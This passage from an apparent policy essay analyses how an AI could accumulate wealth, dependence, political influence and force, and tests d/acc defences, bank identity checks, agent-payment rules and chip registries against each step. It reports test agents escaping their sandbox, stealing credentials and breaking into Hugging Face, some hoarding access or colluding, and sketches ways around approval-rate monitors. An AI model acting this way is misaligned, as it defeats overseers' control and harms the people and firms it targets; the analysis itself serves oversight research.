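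Capture of rule-making takes away that freedom. It could happen without an AI holding office or bribing anyone, if legislators blocked every serious restriction because their voters, donors and tax revenue all depended on AI-run companies. Lobbying alone is weak evidence of capture, since nearly every industry lobbies. Stronger evidence would be that a legislature could no longer pass and enforce a rule that cost those companies a lot, even when most voters wanted it.

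Control of force matters most, because a court order is useful only if someone can carry it out. People could probably recover from a great deal of dependence on AI, and of AI influence over politics, if human police would still enter a data centre and switch off the machines. They could not recover if the police relied on systems that the AI could disable, or if automated forces would not follow the order. A government could end up in that position by buying better software for its police and army, as Buterin feared with Palantir.

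An AI that controlled force could take over even without much wealth. Even without force, an AI could keep people from acting against it for decades if they depended on its services and it had captured rule-making, because the dependence and the capture each make the other harder to undo. But a financial crisis, a failure of the AI's services or a dispute between AI-run companies might give people a chance to take back control. They would be much more likely to succeed if they still had staff who knew how to run essential services and officials willing to enforce the law.

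## Testing defensive technologies against each step of the route

Once an AI controlled the police or could block any law it disliked, people would have few ways to resist it, so a defence programme would have to act earlier. The table compares d/acc's four kinds of defence with the steps that might take the example firm from its first sale to power that nobody could take back. The middle columns list what each kind could stop or weaken. The last column shows what would remain if the AI obeyed the law and told no lies.

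| Step | Physical | Biological | Cyber | Information | If the AI is lawful and honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Nothing | Nothing | Break-ins at customers or rivals | Scams, false claims about a product | Nothing |
| Holding money | Nothing | Nothing | Theft of bank logins and wallet keys | Forged identity papers | Nothing |
| Buying compute | Nothing | Nothing | Hijacked servers, stolen model files | False names given to cloud companies | Nothing |
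| Making people depend on it | Reliance on distant suppliers | Reliance on distant vaccine makers | Sabotage of competing products | Deceptive sales talk | Local supplies make it easier to leave |
| Gaining political influence | Nothing | Nothing | Stolen emails, tampering with votes | Fake accounts, covert propaganda | AI advisers can point out slanted arguments |
| Using force | Drones and robots | Engineered diseases | Attacks on power grids and weapons | Campaigns to discourage resistance | Does not arise |

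Physical and biological defences do not apply at four of the six steps. They are most useful against dependence. Buterin values solar power and batteries partly because they make communities more resilient, and a town with them could hold out longer against an AI-run electricity company. Local stocks and production might let the hospitals in the earlier example manage without their supply AI for six months instead of two weeks. The hospitals could then bargain harder, but with a replacement two years away, a threat to switch the AI off would not be credible.

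Cyber and information defences have something to act on at every step, but nearly always only if the AI steals, sabotages or deceives.

### Why a sale gives defences nothing to stop

Security tools depend on the difference between what someone has and has not allowed. A password, for example, keeps out everyone but the account's owner. When a business subscribes to the example firm's invoicing program, it installs the software, approves the monthly payment and gives the program access to its customer list. The business's firewall should let all this through, because the business has chosen to do it.

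The buyer usually gains as well. Suppose a subscription costs $30 a month and saves $50 of an employee's time, so each customer is $20 a month better off. If the firm has 100,000 customers, one who cancels for fear of an AI takeover loses that $20 and cuts the firm's income by 0.001%. Even a seriously worried customer would have little reason to cancel unless the others did too. Defensive technology can spread through ordinary self-interest, because filtering the air or patching a computer protects the person who does it as well as everyone else. Cancelling a useful subscription, however, costs the customer money, and almost all the benefit goes to other people.

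Better info-defence might even help the firm grow. If the firm exaggerated its savings, the loyal personal AI that Buterin advocates could catch the exaggeration. But if the product was the best available, the same AI would recommend it, unless its owner had also asked it to consider the effect on society.

Consent is sometimes less clear. A customer who believed a lie has not properly agreed, which is why the law often lets victims of fraud cancel a contract. A customer with only one possible supplier agrees under pressure. A sale may also harm many people who have no say in it, such as a competitor's employees. Info-defence can expose the lie, but it does not help a customer without alternatives or an employee who loses a job.

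### Where an AI would still run into defences

An AI that began as an escaped copy would first have to get its files out of its developer's computers. Good security might prevent that, closing off one of the starting positions described earlier. An AI that already ran a company, or that anyone could download, would not need to escape.

Current agents also seem bad at staying honest under pressure. Ordinary filters could catch the fake invoices and spam that models sent in the Bottleneck Labs test. A more capable AI would need such tricks less, and one that planned years ahead would risk more by using them.

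NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* reports that large American banks have been blocking third-party AI agents from making transactions in customers' accounts. It also describes a criminal investigation that Arizona announced in November 2026 into the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". The banks' block applies regardless of what an agent does with the money, so it could stop the example firm's AI even though the founder willingly gave it the login. But it would also stop the harmless shopping agent, and the founder could move to a provider that accepts agents.

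### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly every stage of the attack involved something defenders could try to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. They were not allowed to access the internet or communicate with each other, but they could install software through an internal package server. They learned to leave messages on that server and to make it contact outside websites for them.

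OpenAI rebuilt the server after it failed on 4 July, but by 8 July the agents had regained both abilities. On 10 July an agent pieced together 14 Hugging Face credentials from material publicly exposed online and shared them. Over the next two days, agents used stolen access and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and collect more passwords.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. It then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

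These defences limited the damage but didn't prevent the break-in. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be linked to ExploitGym or a similar test. Stronger safeguards at OpenAI might have worked better. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

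Much of this account comes from the two companies involved. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the first messages in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

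The agents might have got what they wanted by asking. One proposed sending "ONE polite email" to a dataset's owner to request access. Another objected because the email would have gone out through systems they had broken into. If the request had come from an ordinary account and the owner had said yes, Hugging Face would have had no intrusion to detect. The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for later attacks, although someone with a payment card could have rented computing power there.

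OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is some evidence for the instrumental convergence argument. Agents with a budget could try to buy the same things. OpenAI's monitor might notice an AI planning to make itself indispensable, but OpenAI improved it by studying cheating and unauthorised communication. A developer also cannot use such a monitor on copies of the AI that run elsewhere.

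Incident counts can also miss lawful accumulation. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). No court has tested the allegation, and IBTimes UK points out that it does not mean 80 successful attacks. People count an incident when they recognise that an agent has broken a rule, so an agent that made only permitted, profitable trades would not appear in the total.

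### Whether rivals could keep up

Buterin's wish to spread AI capabilities widely addresses this route better than the defences in the table. He argues that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Spreading AI would affect trade as well as attacks. If the example firm's competitors had equally good AI, they could copy its program and charge less. In the hedge fund example, if wider access to AI cut the relative growth factor from 2 to 1.1, the catch-up time would rise from about 13 years to about 97.

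The break-in offers some support for spreading AI widely. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A widely available model helped Hugging Face understand an attack that came mainly from an unreleased one, though only after the agents had got in.

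In *Balance of Power*, an essay from December 2025, Buterin also addressed economic power. *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* summarises his view that economies of scale are growing faster than the forces that used to offset them, and that the answer is mandatory diffusion of technology. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* describes another of his remedies, adversarial interoperability, which means making products that work with a dominant company's products without its permission, as makers of cheap printer cartridges do. A competitor could use this method to let the example firm's customers move their records elsewhere.

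But a government would have to mandate the diffusion, and dominant companies can often block or sue anyone who connects without permission. Spreading AI would also do little about Kulveit and colleagues' worry, because thousands of evenly matched AI-run firms could keep each other's profits low while people still lost their jobs and influence.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that rivals would survive. He suggests that misaligned AI with an early lead could eliminate them by arranging a merger through political manoeuvring, or simply by "driving rival companies out of business with superior products". Selling better products is the clearest case of the lawful route, because the rivals' customers would leave by choice and defensive technology would have nothing to block.

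The two sides also disagree about how far behind the defenders could be without losing. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AI six months behind a misaligned leader would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of making an AI safe to delay a careful company by more than that. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies rapid AI progress, replied in the same discussion that a takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a six-month lag seems fine.

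Davidson's answer is persuasive about factories and drones, but customers can switch software in an afternoon. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a lag that left time to install air filters could still be long enough for a company to lose most of its customers. Contracts, habit and some buyers' preference for two suppliers would slow the switch.

### Whether misaligned AI would build the defences

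If the leading AI had driven out its rivals, it would also be the main source of new defensive technology. Kokotajlo thinks it could fund many impressive d/acc projects and neglect the few that would stop a takeover. Bad intent would be hard to prove, because people disagree about which projects matter most. He compares this to OpenAI, which he says avoids a scandal while neglecting reforms that would limit its power.

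Davidson thinks neglect would be easier to spot. A developer could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. The developer could then train it not to, and might remove the misalignment in the process.

Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, objected to the comparison with OpenAI. He argued that a few non-profits might fail to sway OpenAI, but the American government and most of civil society together could, and that a developer's staff have that kind of power over their AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining one where the leaders trusted it and a few junior employees were suspicious.

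Davidson thought it unlikely that a company would make this much effort. His test would work best while human experts could still match the AI's ideas. It would detect a missing proposal more easily than a good proposal that the AI carried out badly. A second AI could check the first, but Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, warned that even hundreds of AI companies would use similar data and training methods, so their systems might share the same flaws.

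Defences can also arrive late without sabotage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before the first cases appeared. He said that even Covid did not lead to large investments in fast defences against the next disaster.

Davidson's other answer is that AI systems might betray each other. Finnveden expects several misaligned systems to cooperate against people and share the gains. Davidson replied that if even one of them sided with people, it could expose the rest. He argued that people could offer it a reward backed by courts and contracts, while conspirators planning to break the law would be less reliable partners. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or that they could judge which system was telling the truth once AI was far more capable than they were.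 Davidson accepted that superintelligent AI would become good at making useful deals and that humans might not.

The July break-in suggests that agents do not always cooperate with each other. OpenAI reports that some refused to join in, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Others dropped their objections when another agent ordered them to proceed. OpenAI traced its agents' role after a security alert on 19 July, six days after the last recorded activity at Hugging Face.

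On the lawful route, an AI would have no criminal plot to reveal. Rewarding informers with property, such as the "big bitcoin wallet" Finnveden suggested, would also give an AI the kind of wealth this route depends on.

### Whether defences stop wealth becoming coercion

Even if d/acc did nothing to stop an AI from getting rich, it could make that wealth less dangerous. Suppose an AI values a successful attack at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued trade at 40. Attacking is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If defences cut that chance from 60 to 20 per cent, the AI does better by continuing to trade.

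That would be much better than a war, and people would have more time to tax, regulate or break up the AI's companies. But good defences would also push a calculating AI towards lawful accumulation, so limits on that route would matter more if d/acc succeeded.

Money can also buy military strength. Kokotajlo agrees that countermeasures could prevent a sudden, total victory. But he points out that France, for example, would still have to defeat an army of robots from the world's largest economies, even if its power grid resisted every hack. Finnveden suggests that governments could use AI from different companies in different military units, though he worries that these systems might all be misaligned and cooperate with each other.

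A rich AI might also buy the companies that make the defences. Buterin notes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and hardware, are proprietary. An owner could raise the price, stop the updates or close the business, generally without breaking the law. Open designs are safer in this respect because a new owner cannot take back copies that other people already have. Buterin wants better public funding for open projects, mainly because he thinks they earn more trust and create less rivalry.

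### How far the claim holds

Defences have almost nothing to act on when an honest AI earns money, saves it and buys compute. They have more to act on when an AI gains power through dependence and political influence, because local supplies and independent advice can help people refuse a bad bargain. They can also act against an AI that has to steal its own files to get started, or one that finishes with an attack. But if dependence and control over rule-making were enough for a takeover, the AI might never need to attack, and the defences against force would never be used.

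Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour is not practical. Neither approach fits the example firm, which has harmed no customers and committed no crime. A legislature could change this by requiring every company to have a person who can really stop it. An AI that wanted to carry on without one would then have to forge documents or lie to officials, which defences against deception could detect.

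## Monitoring money: identity checks, transaction records and rules for AI agents

Anti-money-laundering law already requires banks to find out who owns or controls a company, so banks are a natural place to look for a company that no person can stop. The law exists to keep criminals from hiding or spending what they make. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the global standards. *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (FATF, 2026) describes FATF's purpose as protecting the financial system against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, and an AI that grows rich lawfully does none of these things.

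### How banks look for dirty money

Someone launders money by making the proceeds of a crime look like lawful income. A drug dealer might buy a restaurant, invent customers and pay drug money into the bank as the evening's takings. The law differs between countries, but a bank generally takes four steps to catch him:

1. It identifies the customer. A person gives a name, address and date of birth, and the bank checks them against a passport or a database. A company hands over its registration papers and describes its business.
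2. It looks for the beneficial owner, the human who in the end owns or controls the company. Many countries count anyone with more than 25 per cent of the shares and anyone who controls the company in another way. If nobody qualifies, FATF's standards tell the bank to record the most senior manager instead.
3. It watches transactions. Software compares payments with what the bank expects from that kind of customer and raises an alert when something looks odd. An analyst then reads the records and may ask the customer for an invoice.
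4. It reports suspicion. If the analyst still suspects a crime, the bank sends a report to the country's financial intelligence unit, which can pass it to the police. The bank generally may not tell the customer.

Banks call these duties Know Your Customer (KYC).

Banks treat the size of a transaction mainly as a clue to possible crime. A supermarket chain that deposits $50 million a week may get less attention than a student who receives $40,000 from strangers, because the bank expects the supermarket's money. Banks don't add up what a customer owns worldwide or try to find out who does the thinking behind the customer's decisions. If a director really owns her company and its money is clean, the bank has done its duty, whoever or whatever advises her.

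### The example firm at the bank

Suppose the founder of the example firm opens its bank account and expects sales of $30,000 a month. She shows her passport, and the bank records her as the only shareholder and director. All her answers are true, although the AI makes the firm's decisions. As the firm grows, several of its practices could plausibly set off alerts.

| What the bank sees | Why it looks suspicious | What would satisfy the analyst |
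|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of small payments from new payers | Scammers collect money this way | Subscription records and a working product |
| Sales triple within a few months | The firm has outgrown the business she described | Invoices and a new forecast |
| Regular transfers to a cryptocurrency exchange | Criminals use stablecoins to move money abroad | The foreign designer's contract and bills |
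| Most income leaves within days | Accounts that pass on stolen money look like this | Bills from the server company |
| Logins at all hours from a data centre | A thief may have the password | The founder confirms that her own software logs in |

An honest firm can produce all of these documents. The login alert would bring the bank closest to detecting the AI, but the analyst would be checking for theft, and the founder's answer would rule that out.

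After a few years the bank would have the founder's home address and a record of every payment through the account. It would not know whether she could run or close the firm without the AI, what the firm held at other banks or in its own wallets, or what it was saving for. The answers rarely help to find a criminal, so an analyst has little reason to ask. Even if the founder told an analyst that the AI had made every decision since March, the bank would have no crime to report, though it might close the account if its terms forbade the arrangement.

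Identity checks would be a bigger obstacle for an AI without a human founder. An escaped copy could not open an ordinary bank account without forged papers or a person to pose as the owner. A court can also summon a person named in the bank's records.

FATF has discussed AI mostly as a tool for criminals. In October 2025, FATF (2025) agreed a "Horizon Scan" of how criminals can exploit generative AI and AI agents, for example by producing deepfakes for fraud. In its July 2026 update on cryptocurrency, it warned that agents may help attackers find flaws in financial software, according to the compliance company 21 Analytics. In June 2026, FATF (2026) announced that its priorities for 2026 to 2028 are fraud, information sharing and the risk-based approach. Under that approach, banks put the most effort into the customers most likely to be involved in crime, so a software company with clean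 accounts should expect less scrutiny.

In a paper on online fraud, FATF also calls for better information about beneficial owners, according to Lokmat Times' *FATF warns of rising cyber enabled fraud and widening money laundering*. That could expose someone only posing as the owner, but the example firm's founder really does own it.

### Proposals to identify the agent

Proposed Know Your Agent (KYA) checks would establish which AI agent is acting, on whose authority and within what limits. The case for them starts with a gap in payment law. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, explains that most payment rules are written for payments that trace back to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. But if a buyer tells an AI agent to get the latest book on some subject as soon as it comes out,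 at the best price, the buyer never approves the particular payment. If the agent then buys the wrong book, it is unclear who authorised the payment.

Davidovic and Tourpe would divide a payment into three layers. AI works out what the buyer wants and proposes a purchase. Fixed rules then determine whether the purchase may go ahead, and an ordinary payment system moves the money. The rules rely on a mandate, a digitally signed record of who the agent is, what it may do and how much it may spend. They also suggest that regulators consider requiring financial bots to have verifiable identities linked to legal entities, and that people approve high-value payments. The note gives their own views and does not set IMF policy.

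The example firm could meet all these requirements. Its AI would have an identity linked to the firm and a mandate signed by the founder, who readily signs everything.

Singapore has the most detailed scheme. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with a group of banks and technology companies. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its four parts. To see how they work together, suppose a bank has adopted SAFR and one of its agents proposes to pay an $80,000 server bill for a customer:

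- The agent identity component checks that the agent matches its entry in a register.
- The controls repository supplies the rules that apply, perhaps including a limit of $50,000 that the customer has set.
- The disposition engine compares the payment with those rules. It can refuse it, let it through, let it through but flag it for monitoring, or send it to a person. Here it would probably go to a person.
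- The audit log stores the decision in a form that nobody can quietly edit later.

The agent also has to submit a record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Fintech News Singapore reports that a financial firm can build this into its agents or install a gateway that intercepts their requests to other systems. Companies including Mastercard, Visa, Manulife and Circle, which issues a large stablecoin, contributed examples.

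SAFR lets a financial firm keep agents within rules the firm has chosen. If those rules allow growth, they would not stop the example firm from growing, and each institution would have its own log. But the logs could contain evidence that ordinary bank records lack, such as how often a person rejected an agent's proposals.

Adopting SAFR is voluntary, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of future guidance. But Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it. Charltons Quantum cites the fairness and ethics principles that MAS published in 2018, which also began as voluntary guidance and now shape MAS's talks with the firms it supervises. That precedent makes the forecast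 believable, though even a compulsory SAFR would reach only firms that MAS supervises.

Britain is at an earlier stage. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published on 14 July, gives high priority to a "trust framework" for payments by agents, which would include KYA protocols, liability rules and common technical standards. The plan does not specify what a KYA record would contain. Industry would write the standards first, with legislation "where appropriate". The government accepted the recommendations addressed to it, and the Treasury is consulting on payment rules that would cover agents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The plan deliberately concentrates on payments and leaves more complex uses of agents for later.

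Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed the same problems in *Agents of change*, a speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra two weeks before the plan came out. She did not propose any record, but asked how users can safely consent to a series of purchases, who should pay for mistakes, and how to stop each company building its own closed system. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect a human to check everything agents do.

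Her remarks on financial markets come closer to the problem of many agents running on one model. She wants authorities to consider whether the financial system as a whole can "observe and contain" what trading agents do. The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which designs make agents herd, and she raised the possibility of a switch that could halt trading across a market. Such a switch might stop a crash, but nothing would trigger it if agents bought up companies slowly over ten years at fair prices.

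In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, an open standard for verifying AI agent transactions with a tamper-resistant record that both sides can consult in a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

| Scheme | What it would record | What is binding |
|---|---|---|
| IMF staff note | Each agent's identity, the legal entity behind it and its spending mandate | Nothing |
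| SAFR | Each proposed action, with the agent's reason, the rules and the outcome | Nothing, though MAS may come to expect it |
| UK adoption plan | The agent's identity, in a form still to be decided | Nothing yet |
| Verifiable Intent | The buyer's identity and instructions, and the result | Nothing, unless companies agree to use it |
| FATF's Travel Rule | Who sends and who receives money through cryptocurrency firms | The rule, in countries that have put it into law |

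These schemes can establish that an agent has permission to act. They would help a shopper whose agent had bought the wrong shoes, or a bank trying to spot a criminal's bot impersonating a customer's agent.

### What American banks decided

While the standards were being drafted, large American banks made their own decisions. Meta had recently launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, and the banks expected customers to give it their passwords. The National Law Review describes what four of them did between 13 and 20 October 2026:

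- JPMorgan Chase does not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, named Muse and another assistant, Instinct, and cited "rogue agents". Customers can still share read-only information, such as balances, through approved services. Under terms that apply from 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does.
- Charles Schwab, a broker and bank, blocks unauthorised agents from moving clients' money. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said this happens 10 to 20 times a week. Schwab is developing connections through which agents could read information but not make payments.
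- Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its platforms. It permits limited read-only access through certain providers.
- Wells Fargo chose not to block agents. Under terms in force since 24 November, customers use them at their own risk, and the bank treats every transaction by an agent as the customer's own. It accepts no duty to monitor agents and may cut them off at any time.

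Apart from Dimon's remark, the reasons come from the *National Law Review*'s account of the industry's concerns. One is security. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do everything the customer can and leaves no separate trail, so the bank cannot tell the agent from the customer. Banks also fear new kinds of fraud, such as hidden instructions that trick an agent into paying a criminal, and they are unsure who would be liable.

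The banks also worry that agents might move customers' savings elsewhere. Ordinary checking accounts pay about 0.1 per cent interest, while alternatives pay between 3.3 and 5 per cent. An agent that moved $10,000 into an account paying 4 per cent would earn the customer an extra $390 a year, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds. One estimate puts the potential cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Banks therefore have a commercial reason to block agents that serve their customers well. The blocks may not last, since several of the banks are building their own agents.

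The new terms settle payment disputes by making the customer responsible, but they make monitoring harder. If the example firm's AI used the founder's login at Wells Fargo, the bank would treat every payment as hers. An investigator could not later tell from the account how much of the firm's money the AI had directed. Schwab's weekly figure likewise covers only the agents that Schwab recognised.

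Giving agents separate access would leave better records. Each agent could have its own access key and spending limit, and the customer could cancel the key without changing the password. Meta is working on Poppy, a protocol that would let an agent identify itself as acting for a customer. The American rules on sharing bank data could also encourage separate access, but their future is uncertain because a federal court has blocked enforcement of the 2024 version. In August 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent a proposed revision for White House review. The revision has to settle, among other things, who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access.

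### Where the records stop

Banks and regulated cryptocurrency firms can monitor only the money that passes through them. If the example firm keeps stablecoins in a wallet whose key it holds itself, it can pay another such wallet directly, without going through any company that checks identities. Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Highlights Illicit Finance Risks in Stablecoins and Wallets* (2026) notes that these payments can bypass regulated firms.

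FATF's Travel Rule requires cryptocurrency firms to send the names of the payer and payee with each transfer. By July 2026, 83 per cent of the jurisdictions that FATF surveyed had passed laws to apply it, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. However, the rule depends on a firm handling the transfer. FATF also urges countries to recognise the particular risks of stablecoins, but CMS's *Targeted report on stablecoins and unhosted wallets* (2026) explains that FATF's standards do not oblige countries to regulate stablecoin systems beyond the existing rules for cryptocurrency firms.

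Trading and lending have similar gaps. In decentralised finance, software on a blockchain does much of the work of an exchange or a lender. FATF (2026) cites figures showing that people and programs had about $87 billion deposited in such services in May 2026, up from $47 billion three years earlier. That is a lot of money for one AI, but only about four-fifths of the $107 billion that Anthropic raised in November.

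Some sellers do not check buyers' identities. Davidovic and Tourpe describe x402, a standard that lets a website reply to a program with a price, which the program can then pay automatically to receive the service. Conway Cloud, the marketplace where automatons rent servers, also works without accounts or identity checks. These sellers have no customer records for investigators to read, and a KYA register would help only if the sellers chose to consult it.

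The gap is probably widest for small amounts. Anyone can see a large balance on a blockchain, and if it is held in a major stablecoin, the issuer can freeze it. Employees, landlords and tax offices mostly expect to be paid through a bank, and a company selling $100 million of servers will usually want a contract with someone it can sue. An AI could therefore earn and spend modest sums without using a bank, but would find it harder to hire staff or sign a lease. That could change if large suppliers started accepting stablecoins from unidentified buyers. Governments could close the gap by requiring identity checks for every wallet. This would also expose the spending of millions of ordinary people, though cryptographic proofs might reduce the loss of privacy.

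### What a monitor would need to know

To detect autonomous accumulation, a monitor would have to know who controls the assets, how much wealth the AI directs in total, and what it is using that wealth for.

An AI's total holdings are difficult to monitor because nobody sees all of them. Suppose an AI directs 200 companies with $5 million each. Together they have $1 billion, but each bank sees an ordinary small business. A register of beneficial owners could link the companies if they all had the same owner, but not if each had a different founder. KYA records might help if they included the model behind each agent, but they would not necessarily do so. Even then, thousands of unrelated honest firms would share a popular model, so a match would show only that the firms depended on the same supplier.

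To assess the owner's control, a monitor could start with how often the owner has rejected a proposal. Suppose careful owners reject one AI proposal in 200. The chance that a careful owner would approve 1,000 in a row is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. A monitor could therefore use a log like SAFR's to infer that the example firm's founder was probably signing without reading. The evidence would be weaker if the AI's proposals were unusually good, and an AI could try to evade the check by including a few bad ones for her to reject.

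A bank could also run a shorter version of the month-long trial in which a principal withholds approvals. It could ask the founder to phone to cancel the AI's access, then run the account for a week without it. This test would produce false alarms, since many owners would struggle for a week without their bookkeeper.

Testing every company would be wasteful, so a monitor would need to screen them first. Suppose a country has a million companies, AI systems have escaped human control in 10 of them, and the screening catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would find 9 of the 10 and also flag about 10,000 innocent firms. A second, independent test of the same accuracy would leave about 8 real cases and 100 false ones, few enough for people to investigate individually. The second test would have to use different evidence, because a firm flagged only for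 reinvesting all its profit would be flagged again on the same evidence.

Financial intelligence units exist to deal with crime, so a legislature would have to give them, or another body, the power to examine companies that had broken no law. It might limit that power to companies above a certain size, which would spare most small businesses but miss the 200 companies with $5 million each. It could also make the owners of large companies certify every year that they could stop their AI systems. An owner who knew this was false would be lying to the authorities, but the founder of the example firm might sincerely believe it.

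Purpose is the hardest thing to establish from payments. SAFR would record an agent's reason for each action, but the agent supplies the reason. It could write "We need more servers for our customers" when only half the purchase is for them. A monitor could compare spending with what the business requires. If the example firm's customers need $20,000 of computing a month and the firm buys $400,000, someone should ask what the rest is for. The bank would see the $400,000 leave the account, but only the firm and its cloud provider could know how much computing the customers had used.

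## Registering compute: chip records, cloud customer checks and hardware limits

Records of computing hardware could show some of what bank records leave out, and limits on the hardware might stop an AI that no owner could stop.

Compute is a possible choke point, where a few rules could affect every AI. An AI can easily copy its files and divide its money among hundreds of accounts, but each copy needs processors to run on. The chips sit in buildings and draw a lot of power, and they eventually wear out, so even a very rich AI would have to keep buying or renting them. Few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A new factory for such chips costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, so an AI would find it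 hard to replace these suppliers unnoticed.

### A register of chips

A compute registry is a record of who owns or uses large amounts of AI hardware, and where it is. In a simple version, the manufacturer enters each chip's serial number and buyer. Owners report any sale or move and name their largest cloud customers. Officials then check that the chips are at their recorded locations.

The Chip Security Act, an American bill against smuggling, allows checks through inspections, signed statements from companies, and signals that show where a chip is, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Signed statements are easy to provide but depend on the company's honesty. Inspectors can count the chips themselves, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill only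 calls for "periodic" audits. An owner who expected a visit could move chips in or out beforehand, so Rehman, who has no legal training, wants random inspections like those at nuclear sites.

A location signal can work by timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

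d ≤ ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. An owner could make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but could not make it seem closer without extracting the key.

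In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, but its later actions support him. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

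### Identity checks on cloud customers

An AI would probably rent chips before it bought any, so a register of owners would mostly list cloud companies. Customer checks would add the tenants. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed such checks for American cloud providers. The Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, and it was worried about foreign hackers using American servers. The law firm Blank Rome describes three parts:

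- Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would verify customers' identities, much as banks do.
- The Commerce Department could bar particular foreign people or countries from using American cloud services.
- Cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might help with cyberattacks.

A cloud company cannot tell which customers are foreign without knowing something about all of them, so Americans would probably have to answer questions too. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF supported the aim of the customer checks but thought they would be ineffective, hurt American cloud companies and put customers' data at risk.

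ITIF's doubts about effectiveness concern hackers, who can lie or steal an identity. The checks would be more useful against an AI without a human founder. Conway Cloud rents servers to any program with a funded wallet, but a seller subject to strict checks would have to ask who was behind the program. An escaped copy would then need forged papers, a willing person or stolen access, and defences against fraud and hacking could act on the forgery and the theft. The example firm would pass the checks because its founder would send her passport.

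### Buterin's weekly signatures

Buterin backs a "soft pause", an emergency cut in the world's compute. Manufacturers would build a small trusted module into every industrial AI chip. The chip would keep running only if the module received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties.

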